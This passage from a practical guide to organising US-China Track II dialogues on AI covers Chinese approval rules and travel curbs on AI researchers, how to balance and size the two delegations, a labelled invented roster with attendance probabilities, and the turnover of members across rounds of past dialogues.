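Jia reported that some institutes required approval before an expert could meet a foreigner or speak to foreign media, even inside China. Some also demanded a detailed record of the conversation afterwards and allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner. According to the South China Morning Post's English account, some institutes required "the approval of two persons" for a meeting, but in the Chinese text, which Zhang quotes, the rule is that at least two people must go to the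 meeting together.

Having a second colleague present affects a dialogue much more than needing two signatures, which only adds delay. It changes the conversation, especially the private talk over dinner, where people tend to say what they left out of the session. The limit on repeat meetings could be even worse, because two rounds a year would use up the allowance and leave none for a planning visit.

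Jia argued that the restrictions harmed the government. He wrote that experts who can't talk to foreigners give worse advice about them, and that some had missed conferences because approval came too late. He wanted think tanks and institutes to approve international conferences themselves. Under his proposal, only the few experts with access to confidential information would still need approval for exchanges, and the state would give money and other support to scholars organising conferences. The reports from 2025 suggest that the authorities tightened the restrictions instead.

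Zhang cautions that Jia's examples are anecdotes, and Jia is a scholar of international relations. Natural scientists generally face less political interference, though universities watch them more closely for leaks of classified technology. An AI dialogue may attract both kinds of scrutiny because it combines foreign policy with a sensitive technology.

### What Chinese scholars say about the rules

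Most of the scholars whose writings Zhang reviewed criticised the rules indirectly. They observed that efforts to make Chinese academia more international had achieved little, and then suggested that the rules on exchanges might be an area for reform.

Some explained why their colleagues would rather stay at home. Wang Wen of Renmin University wrote that it is hard to use language foreigners can relate to while keeping to the official narrative. A remark made abroad can bring criticism at home from colleagues, officials or social media users. Foreign contacts also don't count in an academic's career evaluation, so the paperwork may bring no reward. Chen Wenling, of a Beijing think tank, proposed a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for what scholars say abroad, which suggests that scholars now expect little tolerance for mistakes.

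Security warnings have added to the reluctance. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to expand exchanges. Han's *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* reports that American officials later complained that China's Ministry of State Security had described academic exchanges as a cover for espionage, and that Chinese academics had then withdrawn from US programmes. The complaint gives only the American side.

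Zhang thinks Beijing wants exchanges on its own terms rather than an end to them, and that some of the obstacles are by-products of domestic campaigns. The study appeared in 2022, when the pandemic had stopped nearly all travel, so it could not show how the 2019 reform worked in practice. Every commentary it drew on came from the social sciences and humanities, so it does not cover what AI researchers thought.

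### Differences between employers

The procedure depends on who employs the participant. The rows on think tanks and retired officials are partly inference, because published rules mostly cover universities.

| Participant | Who probably decides | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| University professor | The university, sometimes with the city's foreign affairs office | No slot in the annual plan, or a late letter |
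| University leader | The same offices, plus the organisation department | More signatures and closer attention |
| Think-tank researcher | The institute, if it has the power, or the ministry above it | Sensitivity about foreign influence |
| Serving official | Superiors and the ministry's foreign-affairs staff | Bans on ordinary exchange trips |
| Retired official | Probably the former employer | A passport not yet returned |
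| AI company researcher | A government agency, if it has restricted the person | Rules that few people have seen |

Clearance varies widely among think tanks. Zhang found that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the largest in the field, seems able to approve its own employees' activities. But the academy has reason to be careful, since the Party's disciplinary body accused it in 2014 of being ideologically infiltrated by foreign forces.

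Serving officials have the least freedom to travel. Since 2003, high-ranking officials and those who handle state secrets have had to report foreign travel in advance, and border officers have their names. Some cities also make retired public employees wait two years to get their passports back. If this applies to a retired diplomat or officer, the wait covers the period when their government contacts are most useful, and a meeting in Beijing may be the only way to hear from that person face to face.

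### Travel limits on AI company researchers

Until recently, staff of private Chinese companies could mostly travel as they liked. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States (summarised for Reuters in Timsina 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris.

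This was advice, not a ban, as GZERO Media (2025) noted. In May 2026 it became a requirement for selected founders, researchers and executives, who now needed approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). The authorities chose them for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's anonymous sources could not say how many people the restrictions covered.

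Four months later, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report relayed in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The article adds that this was not a total ban and might not cover every restricted person's family. Beijing reportedly planned to add more people over time.

New border rules also took effect on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the authorities can refuse exit to citizens who have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years. In *841 号令深度解读*, 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, found that the rules add no general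 requirement to get approval before travelling.

The new rules still matter to a researcher considering a dialogue, because an engineer who explains too much about a training method could later be accused of exporting technology. Many conveners want to ban technical specifics anyway to prevent leaks, and such a ban now also protects Chinese participants. The convener should put the ban in the written agenda so that the engineer can show it to an employer.

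Conveners can still invite company researchers. They can ask the company whether a researcher needs government approval, but should accept a vague answer, since people may not be free to discuss their own restrictions. Safety testers are probably easier to clear than leading model builders, just as they are easier to bring during the distillation dispute. But a delegation made up only of people the state considers replaceable will know less about the newest systems.

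### How approval changes the delegation

Whoever controls approval also partly controls who attends. An institution can refuse one person and offer another, cut a group to fit a quota, or send a colleague along. There seems to be no public record of Chinese authorities replacing a participant in an AI dialogue, so how often this happens is unclear. The rules would easily allow it, and the two-person rule is designed to add someone to the trip.

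Many changes will have ordinary explanations. At Peking University's School of International Studies, two full heads could not travel at the same time, so a convener who invited both could lose one. Other changes may be deliberate. If a university replaces an outspoken professor with a deputy director who has never written about AI, the convener should ask the co-host what happened, then judge the substitute by what the seat requires. The convener can reasonably decline a substitute who can't do the job, if the co-host can explain the decision without embarrassing anyone.

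Guests' job titles need checking too. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *出访项目正式报批* tells applicants to note any difference between the identity they use with foreigners and their actual one. The reason may be harmless, as when a Party secretary who is also a professor travels as a professor. But a guest's name card may omit their most important post, so the convener can ask what other positions they hold.

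Approval may also be a sign of official interest, depending on who gave it. When a university clears a professor for a routine visit, the convener learns only that nobody objected. A government agency's approval for a restricted AI researcher to attend would be a much stronger sign, because an official would have had to consider the risk and accept responsibility for it. Refusal is harder to interpret, because it might reflect political disapproval but might just as easily mean that the department had used up its trips for the year.

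Participants whose attendance sends a strong signal will probably speak less candidly. An agency that approves someone individually may also tell them what to say and expect a full account afterwards. Some travellers have to promise not to speak ill of China while abroad. A participant with routine approval from their own university is under less pressure, but must still submit a trip report within a month.

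Whether high-level approval or quiet clearance is worth more depends on the dialogue's purpose. A group designing a crisis channel needs to know that Beijing takes it seriously, and can put up with a few prepared speeches. A technical group gains little from official enthusiasm and should choose people whom their own institutions can clear quietly. A dialogue on policy options could reasonably include one or two participants with high-level approval and fill the remaining seats with people who attracted no special attention. The convener should ask the co-host which office approved each person, and not treat the arrival of a delegation as an endorsement.

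### What the convener can do

The most useful step is to find a Chinese co-host early. A co-host knows which office decides, what wording causes trouble and when to avoid asking. Foreign organisations are at a disadvantage on their own because education ministry guidance from 2013 called for strict limits on conferences held by foreign NGOs. The co-host should see the draft agenda before the invitation letters go out, because its staff will have to defend it.

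Formal letters should then go out three or four months ahead. Applications usually have to start at least two months ahead, and sending the letters that late leaves no time to correct a missing signature. Each letter should name one guest and match the final dates exactly.

Alternates need their own letters at the same time as the first-choice guests. A replacement who hears about the meeting three weeks beforehand has almost no chance of getting a passport and visa in time. The co-host should agree on the names in advance, and the convener should either tell alternates that they are alternates or explain that everyone who obtains approval can come. How many people to invite depends on how likely each guest is to drop out, which is covered in the worked example for assembling the delegations.

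If travel abroad is blocked, the meeting can move to China. Chinese participants then need no passport, and people whom the authorities would never let leave the country may be able to attend an afternoon meeting at a local university. *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy 2024) describes two conferences on rebuilding academic ties that the Washington think tank CSIS organised in 2023 with an institute at Peking University. The first, in Beijing, brought together 17 Chinese scholars and 12 Americans. The second, in Washington, had 12 participants from Chinese institutions and 18 from American ones.

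Approval may explain some of the fall in Chinese numbers, but American numbers rose by about as much, so distance and busy schedules probably explain a large part of it. Alternating between the two countries let each side bring in people who would not have made the long trip. The organisers also thanked both foreign ministries for handling visas quickly. They described the discussions as candid, with as many disagreements within each side as between the two. They were describing their own event, but their account suggests that participants can speak openly at a meeting in Beijing.

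Meeting in China does not remove the need for approval. The Chinese host has to apply to hold the event, and Zhang reports that scholars may need approval even for events inside China if foreigners organise them. The Chinese host should therefore be the formal organiser. Meeting in Hong Kong does not avoid the requirement either, because mainland university staff need official approval to travel there for work. Some Americans, particularly company staff, may be unable to attend a meeting in China.

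Attending by video may also require advance approval. In 2020 many Chinese universities began to regulate online events much like physical ones. Scholars had to apply 15 days before attending a foreign webinar and three months before organising an international one. Zhang found almost identical wording in the rules of universities in different parts of the country and suspected that government authorities had coordinated it, but found no national document. The rules may have changed since, so the convener should check with each institution. It is safest to include an online session as a fallback in the original application, because two weeks before the meeting may be too late to request one.

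### American permissions and visas

Americans have fewer forms, but some need permission too. Professors and think-tank scholars can usually accept an invitation themselves, while company staff need their employer's agreement and former officials who still hold a security clearance normally have to report foreign travel. Visa problems can keep people on either side from attending. Zhang recalls that the United States cancelled some Chinese scholars' visas during President Trump's first term. In Zhang's view, the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, also targeted scholars of Chinese origin, and these developments made many researchers in China wary. The convener should ask early whether anyone has been refused a visa, and offer a letter for the consulate that matches the one for the employer. Meeting in Switzerland or Singapore avoids the need for an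 American visa, though Chinese participants will still need approval from home.

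## Assembling the two delegations, with a worked example

Eight people who are each a good choice can still make a poor delegation, for example if seven of them teach at the same university or only one has ever tested a model. Before inviting anyone, the convener therefore has to consider the whole group, including its size, the balance between the two sides, and who has the right to choose its members.

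### Size and balance

Burgess and Burgess, in their handbook for the United States Institute of Peace, describe workshops with ten or twenty participants. Groups that small give each person more time to speak. In six hours of discussion, each of 16 people gets about 22 minutes, but each of 40 gets only nine, which is barely enough to read out a position.

Nobody votes in a Track II dialogue, so one extra person on either side does no harm. A November 2025 dialogue in Los Angeles, which included AI among its topics, had thirteen American and twelve Chinese participants, according to NCUSCR's *U.S.-China People's Dialogue*. But a delegation outnumbered two to one may feel it is on trial. The two sides should also agree on who counts as a delegate, because interpreters, note-takers and observers can easily turn a delegation of eight into one of twelve.

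Delegations of the same size can still take part on unequal terms. Burgess and Burgess warn organisers of joint projects against reproducing the parties' existing imbalance of money and skills. In an AI dialogue, this could happen if every test on the agenda were American, which would leave the Chinese delegation only watching.

Once the heads of delegation are matched by rank, the convener only needs to check the overall balance of seniority, so that one side doesn't have three former ministers and the other none. If one side adds a former vice minister late, the other needs enough notice to respond.

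The right share of technical people depends on the dialogue's purpose. Guest and colleagues have in mind dialogues whose participants mostly have a technical background in AI. That mix suits a meeting about testing, but a group designing a crisis channel might need only two or three such people on each side. The share should be similar in both delegations, or one side will keep asking questions that nobody on the other side can answer.

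Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, but retired officials and standards experts may be less comfortable in it. Guest and colleagues suggest choosing participants partly for fluency, but acknowledge that this would exclude some promising people. Interpreters slow the conversation and need to know the subject. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security", and an interpreter who picks the wrong one can change a technical remark into a military one. It is best to offer interpretation to everyone, so that nobody has to admit to needing it.

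There seems to be no evidence on the best mix of ages. A delegation chosen by function will usually include several generations, because people who test models tend to be young and retired officials are older. If nobody in the delegation is under 40, the convener should check whether any member has tested a model recently.

### The scholarly exchange dialogue of 2023

The two conferences on academic ties that CSIS and Peking University held in 2023 had nearly balanced delegations, though the published counts differ. *Scott Rozelle Joins Track Two Diplomacy Efforts on Scholarly Exchange*, published by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, lists 10 Americans and 12 Chinese at the Beijing meeting, while the organisers counted 12 and 17.

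The acknowledgements in Kennedy's volume help explain the difference. They list 11 US-based scholars (not counting Kennedy) and 12 Chinese scholars who attended both conferences. The regular members were therefore almost equal in number, and everyone else attended only the conference their own side hosted. The imbalance does no harm as long as the visitors know beforehand that the hosts will outnumber them.

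The two sides were less balanced by institution. Eight of the ten Chinese participants who wrote chapters for the volume worked at Peking University, while the 15 US-based authors came from 13 institutions. Peking University was the host, which probably made its staff easier to recruit and clear. But Americans who wanted to know how Chinese universities in general saw the problem heard mostly from one of them.

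AI was one of many subjects, alongside economics, history and climate research. Matt Sheehan wrote about it on the American side, and Lei Shaohua and Qi Haotian on the Chinese side. Lei attended only the Beijing conference, so in Washington each delegation had one author on AI. That was enough for a general discussion of scholarship, but a dialogue about AI would have ended if either person had dropped out.

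The organisers kept officials out of the delegations and arranged for delegates to visit them instead. According to Stanford's SCCEI, the group in Beijing visited the foreign ministry, the US embassy, the Xinhua news agency and the American Chamber of Commerce. If a delegation lacks access to officials, visits like these can provide some without taking up a seat.

### Who chooses the members

If each side chooses its own members, they are easier to get approved and more likely to feel the dialogue is theirs. But a host institution may send its favourites, or whoever its superiors prefer. A convener who chooses everyone can make sure each member is there for a reason, but will misjudge people in a country they know only from outside.

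Burgess and Burgess illustrate the danger with a story about the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach. Lederach spoke fluent Spanish and had studied the local culture before running a mediation course in Guatemala. He asked two participants to act out a family dispute, and another told them afterwards that they had looked like gringos. Lederach has worked with local partners ever since. An American convener with excellent Mandarin could similarly misjudge which professor a ministry listens to.

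As a compromise, the convener and a co-convener from each country can agree in writing on what each seat is for. Each co-convener then proposes two names per seat. The other side may object that a candidate can't do the job, but not to the candidate's opinions. This follows the handbook's advice to work out selection criteria with local partners so that all sides see the process as fair. Burgess and Burgess also recommend screening people before inviting them, because screening them afterwards is much harder.

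The choice of co-convener narrows the pool of likely participants. The Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, holds its U.S.-China dialogue with the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials. The delegations that met in San Francisco in November 2023 were made up of former officials, academics and business leaders, according to the group's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023*. A computer science institute would probably have recruited quite different people as co-convener.

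### Participants from third countries

Guest and colleagues think it would generally help to include people from other countries, even if the main aim is to improve safety work in the United States and China. With only two delegations, participants easily treat a gain for one as a loss for the other, and a few people from elsewhere may make this less likely. They can also supply missing expertise. A broader meeting may look more legitimate to countries that resent great powers settling things between themselves, and critics at home will find it harder to describe as consorting with a rival.

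Every additional country brings its own views and interests, which makes agreement harder. Adding countries could also tilt the meeting against China. Guest and colleagues cite a 2022 count of the ten countries that produced the most AI research. Apart from the United States, China and India, all were clear US allies. A convener who simply invited the best foreign experts could leave the Chinese delegation facing eight Americans and four people from allied countries. Choosing people from neutral or China-friendly countries would correct this, but some of them might know less about the subject.

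Former employees of Britain's AI safety institute are obvious candidates for expertise in testing, but Britain is one of America's closest allies. The convener could invite one of them together with a tester from Singapore and perhaps a researcher from India. Two or three such people are enough for a meeting of 16, and they should attend as individuals, not as a third delegation.

Third-country participants aren't needed as referees. Saunders and colleagues describe three long-running dialogues that were always chaired jointly by senior participants from the two sides. One was the Dartmouth Conference, which brought Americans and Soviets together starting in 1960. The other two were American–Chinese, including a series that the Kettering Foundation and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences began in 1986. A group designing a direct channel between Washington and Beijing might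 prefer no third-country participants, because each side may be more willing to discuss its weaknesses without outsiders present.

### An invented roster for a dialogue on dangerous capabilities

Suppose a convener wants to hold a two-day dialogue on testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Each side has eight seats. The candidates below are invented types, and the ratings are rough guesses. Where the two sides differ, the American rating comes first. For company testers, "access" means access to their own managers.

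| Function | American candidate | Chinese candidate | Standing | Access | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads the delegation and gets its conclusions heard | Eminent computer scientist | Eminent computer scientist | High | Moderate / high | High / moderate |
| Explains how a developer tests its own models | Safety tester at a frontier AI company | Safety tester at a frontier AI company | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate / low |
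| Checks developers' results from outside | Former CAISI evaluator | Evaluator at a state-backed laboratory | Moderate | Moderate | High / moderate |
| Judges whether a model's answers would really help to make a biological weapon | Biosecurity researcher | Biosecurity researcher | Moderate | Low / moderate | Moderate |
| Judges whether a model could carry out a real cyberattack | Network security researcher | Network security researcher | Moderate | Low / moderate | Moderate / low |
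| Turns a test into a rule or standard | Former regulator | Researcher who drafts technical standards | Moderate | Moderate / high | Moderate |
| Briefs officials before and after the meeting | Former White House official | Retired arms control diplomat | High | High | Moderate |
| Challenges the group's assumptions | Defender of export controls | Scholar suspicious of American safety proposals | Moderate | Moderate | High |

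Five people on each side have a technical background, although the biosecurity researcher's is in biology. The former White House official is there partly because officials sometimes use such meetings to try out ideas. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the White House under President Biden, gives an example in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). After China cut off military talks in 2022, US officials used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how to resume them, at what level and on which topics, and took those ideas back into official negotiations. Someone with Beran's experience would know what Washington might want to find out about testing.

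The two delegations are equal in size, but their ratings are unbalanced. Three Chinese members have high access but only one has high candour, and the reverse is true of the Americans. Ideas would probably reach Beijing more easily than Washington, and more of them would come from the Americans. To correct this, the convener could look for a former regulator whom the current US administration consults, and for a Chinese biosecurity researcher who has openly criticised tests at home.

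Suppose the authorities refuse to let the Chinese company tester travel. The delegation still has its leader, its critic and its three well-connected members, so its ratings barely fall. But nobody left can explain from experience how a Chinese company tests a model before release, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. The outside evaluator can describe how the finished model behaved, but probably wasn't there when the company decided how to respond. The Geneva meetings of 2023 seem to have had the same gap. The American company may also lose interest, since its tester would have to answer questions with no counterpart to question in return.

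Another retired diplomat would bring the delegation back to eight and raise its average ratings, but would not replace what it had lost. A better substitute would be someone who recently left a Chinese developer, or a university researcher who has tested models for one. If neither is available, the company might answer some questions in writing.

Losing the network security researcher would probably do less damage, because many outside evaluators know something about cyberattacks. Before inviting anyone, the convener can go through the roster and ask who else could perform each function if the first choice dropped out.

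### How many people to invite

There seem to be no published attendance rates for AI dialogues, so all the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the convener needs eight Chinese participants and each invited person has a 70 per cent chance of attending, independently of the others. With *n* invitations, the chance that exactly *k* people attend is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For ten invitations, this gives 23.3 per cent for eight people, 12.1 per cent for nine and 2.8 per cent for all ten. The chance of at least eight is the sum, about 38 per cent. Inviting two spare people sounds prudent, but the delegation would still fall short more often than not.

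| Invitations | Chance that at least eight attend | The same, with a 20% chance that all travel stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 31% |
| 11 | 57% | 46% |
| 12 | 72% | 58% |
| 13 | 83% | 67% |
| 14 | 91% | 73% |
| 15 | 95% | 76% |

The right-hand column allows for an event that keeps everyone at home, such as a diplomatic crisis. Governments can also stop a meeting deliberately, and Burgess and Burgess mention visa refusals as one method. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this, every figure in the middle column must be multiplied by 0.8. Inviting more people cannot then raise the chance above 80 per cent, because none of them would be able to travel. The convener can do better only by preparing another way to meet, such as a venue in China or an online session that the institutions have approved in advance.

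Independence is the least realistic assumption. Five professors at one university may all need the same administrator's approval, so they would tend to come or stay away together. This makes a very poor turnout more likely than the table shows, and is another reason to invite people from several institutions.

Too many people may also come. With thirteen invitations, the chance that eleven or more will attend is about one in five. Turning away someone who has spent two months getting permission would be insulting, so the convener needs a large enough room and a few Americans willing to join at short notice.

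American attendance isn't certain either. In May 2026 Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quoted someone as saying it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI. If each American had a 90 per cent chance of coming, ten invitations would give a 93 per cent chance of at least eight attending. With thirteen Chinese invitations, the chance that both delegations reached eight would be about 78 per cent, or 62 per cent after allowing for a possible halt to travel.

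Even a full delegation may lack an essential function. If each candidate has a 70 per cent chance of attending and each of the eight seats has one candidate, the chance that all eight attend is 0.7^8, or about 6 per cent. Inviting two candidates for every seat, 16 in all, would raise the chance of filling all eight functions to only 47 per cent, ignoring the risk of a general halt to travel.

It is more practical to decide which roles the meeting can't do without. In this example, they are probably the company tester, the outside evaluator and the person who briefs officials. Inviting one candidate for each role gives a 34 per cent chance of filling all three. Inviting two for each raises the chance to 75 per cent and uses three of the five spare invitations out of thirteen. The other two could go to people who can fill more than one seat, such as an evaluator who also knows network security.

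### The order of invitations

The convener should first approach the co-conveners and the anchors, people whose acceptance will persuade others to come. One person can be both. The scholarly exchange dialogue began in 2022, during the pandemic, when Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Wang Jisi of Peking University visited each other's countries and each spent several weeks meeting scholars and policy experts, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*. Their institutions organised the larger conferences only after that, when each man could vouch for the other's institution.

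This is also the time to find out whether either government objects, because an objection now would inconvenience only a few people. Kennedy told NPR that Track II dialogues need some government support on both sides to work.

Next, it helps to approach counterparts in pairs. An American company may not want to commit a tester until it knows a Chinese tester is coming, while the Chinese company waits for the Americans. The convener can ask each company whether it would take part if the other did.

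The convener should leave two seats on each side open until most of the other invitees have replied. By then it may be clear that six of the Chinese members work in the same city, that the Americans all served under one president, or that nobody on either side doubts the value of the tests. The open seats are the last chance to correct such problems, so they should not go to people merely because they are pleasant and have asked to come.

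All these approaches have to be informal, because Chinese participants and their alternates need formal letters three or four months before the meeting. A reasonable timetable is to approach the anchors nine months before the meeting, approach the counterparts six months before it, and settle the last seats a month before the letters go out.

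## Keeping a core group over several rounds

After a first meeting, the convener has to decide whom to invite again. Guest and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping the same people and bringing in newcomers, and expect the right balance to vary from case to case. Returning participants form closer relationships and already know the rules, while newcomers bring new contacts and sometimes expertise the group lacks.

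### What a group gains by meeting again

When adversaries first meet, they spend much of the time presenting their case and their grievances, according to Saunders and colleagues. Later, they choose one or two problems to work on jointly. A largely new delegation has to repeat the opening stage instead of starting from the last disagreement, as a returning delegation can.

The Dartmouth Conference, the American–Soviet dialogue that began in 1960, has the longest record of repeated meetings. *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (Defense One, 2016) describes its 146th meeting, held that October. Most of these meetings must have been small, because the 20th full conference took place only a year earlier, according to *Dartmouth Conference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Safekipedia.

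In the early 1980s the Dartmouth Conference set up two standing task forces, one on arms control and one on regional conflicts. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, co-chaired the regional conflicts task force with Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister. In *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, an interview from Russian Peace and Democracy, Saunders said the task force had just held its 24th meeting, which works out at about two a year. Its members stayed mostly the same, according to Safekipedia. Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* describes how Dartmouth participants carried their conversation from one meeting to the next and built up shared knowledge.

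In 1993 three Americans and three Russians from the task force used that experience to start a dialogue between supporters and opponents of the government in Tajikistan, which was then in a civil war. At the third meeting, in August, one participant said the real task was to get negotiations started, but the group could not yet discuss the assurances each side would need. At the fourth, in November, the government's supporters asked whom they would invite, since the opposition was scattered and divided. A month later opposition leaders met in Tehran and agreed on a common platform, which two members of the dialogue signed. The government's supporters questioned them about it for two days at the fifth meeting, then said they would tell their government that a basis for negotiation existed.

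Saunders, who helped run the dialogue, does not claim that it produced the official negotiations that began in April 1994. But the foreign minister at the time said that seeing the two sides work together through five meetings had helped persuade sceptics.

Long-standing members can also notice when the other side's position has changed. In the July 2026 conversation published by Brookings, R. David Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the Chinese government could not keep up with AI's development. Americans say this about their own government so often that a newcomer might not have found it unusual.

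Ryan Hass said in the same conversation that seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had brought "very jagged" progress. Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly became more productive. If this is typical, replacing people after one disappointing round would often be a mistake. But a group that has run out of ideas could use the same reasoning to avoid changing its members. It can guard against this by agreeing in advance to review the membership after, say, three rounds without a new finding or proposal.

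### Return rates in published lists

Published lists give a rough idea of how stable these groups are. The International Dialogues on AI Safety website marks which statements each signatory signed. For the first three statements, it lists 47 people, of whom 20 signed more than one and 11 signed all three. Twelve of the 20 people marked for Oxford signed again in Beijing, and 18 of the 25 marked for Beijing signed again in Venice. The lists under the statements themselves give slightly lower totals.

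Seven people signed in Beijing but not in Venice. Four of them were executives or investors, including the heads of the AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research. They may have signed in Beijing because the meeting was close to home. Zhipu was still represented in Venice, where its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed, so counting only individuals would miss the company's continued participation. The website marks only Fu Ying for the Shanghai statement, although 32 people signed it, so it undercounts repeat signatures. For example, Sam Bowman and He Tianxing signed in both Venice and Shanghai.

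The Digital Economy Dialogue has published fuller records. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations started it in 2019, and Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, leads the American team. The table compares the delegation lists from seven of its eight rounds, leaving out an online meeting in December 2020.

| Earlier round | Next round compared | Chinese members who returned | American members who returned |
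|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, March 2019 | Sanya, December 2019 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Sanya, December 2019 | Online, November 2021 | 3 of 11 | 7 of 9 |
| Online, November 2021 | Online, winter 2022–23 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 14 |
| Online, winter 2022–23 | Suzhou, December 2023 | 11 of 13 | 7 of 15 |
| Suzhou, December 2023 | Washington, October 2024 | 4 of 13 | 6 of 7 |
| Washington, October 2024 | Beijing, October 2025 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 11 |
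| All six comparisons | | 40 of 73 (55%) | 46 of 65 (71%) |

Americans returned more often, but the venue clearly affects the figures. Only four of the 13 Chinese members who attended in Suzhou appeared in Washington ten months later. The American delegation fell from 15 to seven when the group moved from online meetings to Suzhou. Four of the eight Americans who missed Suzhou returned for the Washington round, and three of the nine Chinese members who missed Washington returned for Beijing, so a convener should not assume that a member who misses one round has left the group.

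Counting each person's appearances across the seven lists gives a better picture of the core group. Ten Americans and seven Chinese are on at least four lists. Blair, Stephen Orlins, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster are on all seven. No Chinese participant is on every list, but Hao Yeli and Wen Zhumu are on six. In total, the Chinese side has had 43 participants, about twice the American side's 21.

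Some of the turnover among Chinese participants seems to follow the agenda. In 2021, when semiconductors were one of two main subjects, the National Committee listed the executive chairman of a memory-chip maker and a vice president of the Chinese semiconductor association, neither of whom is on any other list. In 2025, three of the five Chinese newcomers worked on AI strategy or governance. The only American newcomer that year was the founder of a venture firm.

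Such lists leave out a great deal. According to the National Committee's history of the dialogue, ten Americans attended the first round, but the Committee's list from that meeting names nine. The lists do not show who spoke, who phoned a counterpart between rounds, or whether someone who stopped attending had lost interest or been refused permission by an employer. Lists of signatories may also include people who probably did not travel to the meeting, such as Geoffrey Hinton in 2024.

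### How a stable group goes stale

A high return rate can mean that participants trust each other, or only that the convener doesn't like to drop friends. All 20 people the National Committee listed for the December 2023 round in Suzhou had been on an earlier list. AI came first in that round's recommendations, a year after the release of ChatGPT, yet neither delegation had brought in anyone new to discuss it. Most participants had joined when the group mainly discussed data, supply chains and chips, and none worked for a frontier AI company.

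The group has also repeated its recommendations. In March 2019 participants warned that governments were defining national security too broadly. In October 2024 they asked both governments to clarify the term, and according to the National Committee's text, earlier agreements had already included this request. A year later they again asked for a narrower definition. After six years, a new member might reasonably ask whether the group should try a different request, even if this one is sensible and the governments have ignored it.

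The joint position on AI chips did change. In the Suzhou text, the two sides told both governments to avoid export restrictions based on national security. By October 2025, according to the National Committee, both sides expected American restrictions on advanced chips to continue and asked for permits for uses that did not affect security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone had changed their mind, because nine of the 16 Chinese members in 2025 had not been in Suzhou. The seven who had been there would know, which is a good reason never to replace a whole delegation at once.

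Participants can lose access to officials even while they remain on excellent terms with each other. Colin Kahl, for example, has probably lost contacts at the Pentagon. Technical knowledge goes out of date even faster. A newcomer to one series may already belong to the small circle of people who take part in these dialogues. Xiao Qian, who joined the Digital Economy Dialogue in 2025, helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua series. That experience is useful, but her arrival did little to widen the range of participants.

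### When a member leaves or cannot come

Some of the most useful departures are by members who leave for government. Primakov left the Dartmouth task force for a higher post under Mikhail Gorbachev, and Gennady Chufrin took over as co-chair. Three members of the Tajik dialogue became delegates to the official negotiations. The 1997 peace agreement included several ideas from the dialogue's joint memoranda, though Saunders says nobody can know exactly how much the memoranda contributed.

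Something similar happened in a series of meetings on the Middle East run by the American organisation Search for Common Ground. Its president, John Marks, writes in the chapter by Saunders and colleagues that a Lebanese participant became a key adviser to Yasser Arafat, while an Israeli participant from the right advised Benjamin Netanyahu. The two had become friends and kept in almost constant touch. Their promotions meant that someone in office already knew whom to call on the other side, but they don't prove that the meetings were influential, because conveners pick people who are likely to rise anyway.

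When a member leaves the group for a government post, the remaining members may start treating that person's old remarks as the government's new policy. The convener should remind everyone that those remarks were personal, and should brief the new official outside the meetings, as with other serving officials.

A change of employer usually matters less for policy specialists. Triolo and Webster changed employers and stayed in the dialogue, as did Jimmy Goodrich, who moved from the American semiconductor trade association to the RAND Corporation. Other seats seem to have belonged to a company rather than to an individual. The insurer Chubb sent Yancy Molnar to the first round and one of its lawyers to the second, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Memorandum*. Chubb's privacy chief attended the two online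 rounds for which participant lists are available, and Molnar returned in 2024.

A convener should decide early whether each seat belongs to a person or an institution, particularly with AI companies. If a safety tester leaves one developer for another, the new employer may forbid discussion of its models, and the old confidentiality agreement still applies. A seat for someone who can explain a company's tests should stay with that company, if the company will send someone else. The tester may still suit a different seat, such as one for outside evaluation.

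A member who loses favour at home is a more delicate case. Officials may stop reading anything associated with the person, and other members of the delegation may speak less freely in front of them. But if the convener drops the person immediately, the other participants learn that they could lose their own places over one awkward month, and they become more cautious too. A member who has fallen out with the government is also sometimes more candid. The co-convener from that country can best judge whether continued contact would help the person or make matters worse. It is often kindest to let the member quietly miss a round, since they can return later.

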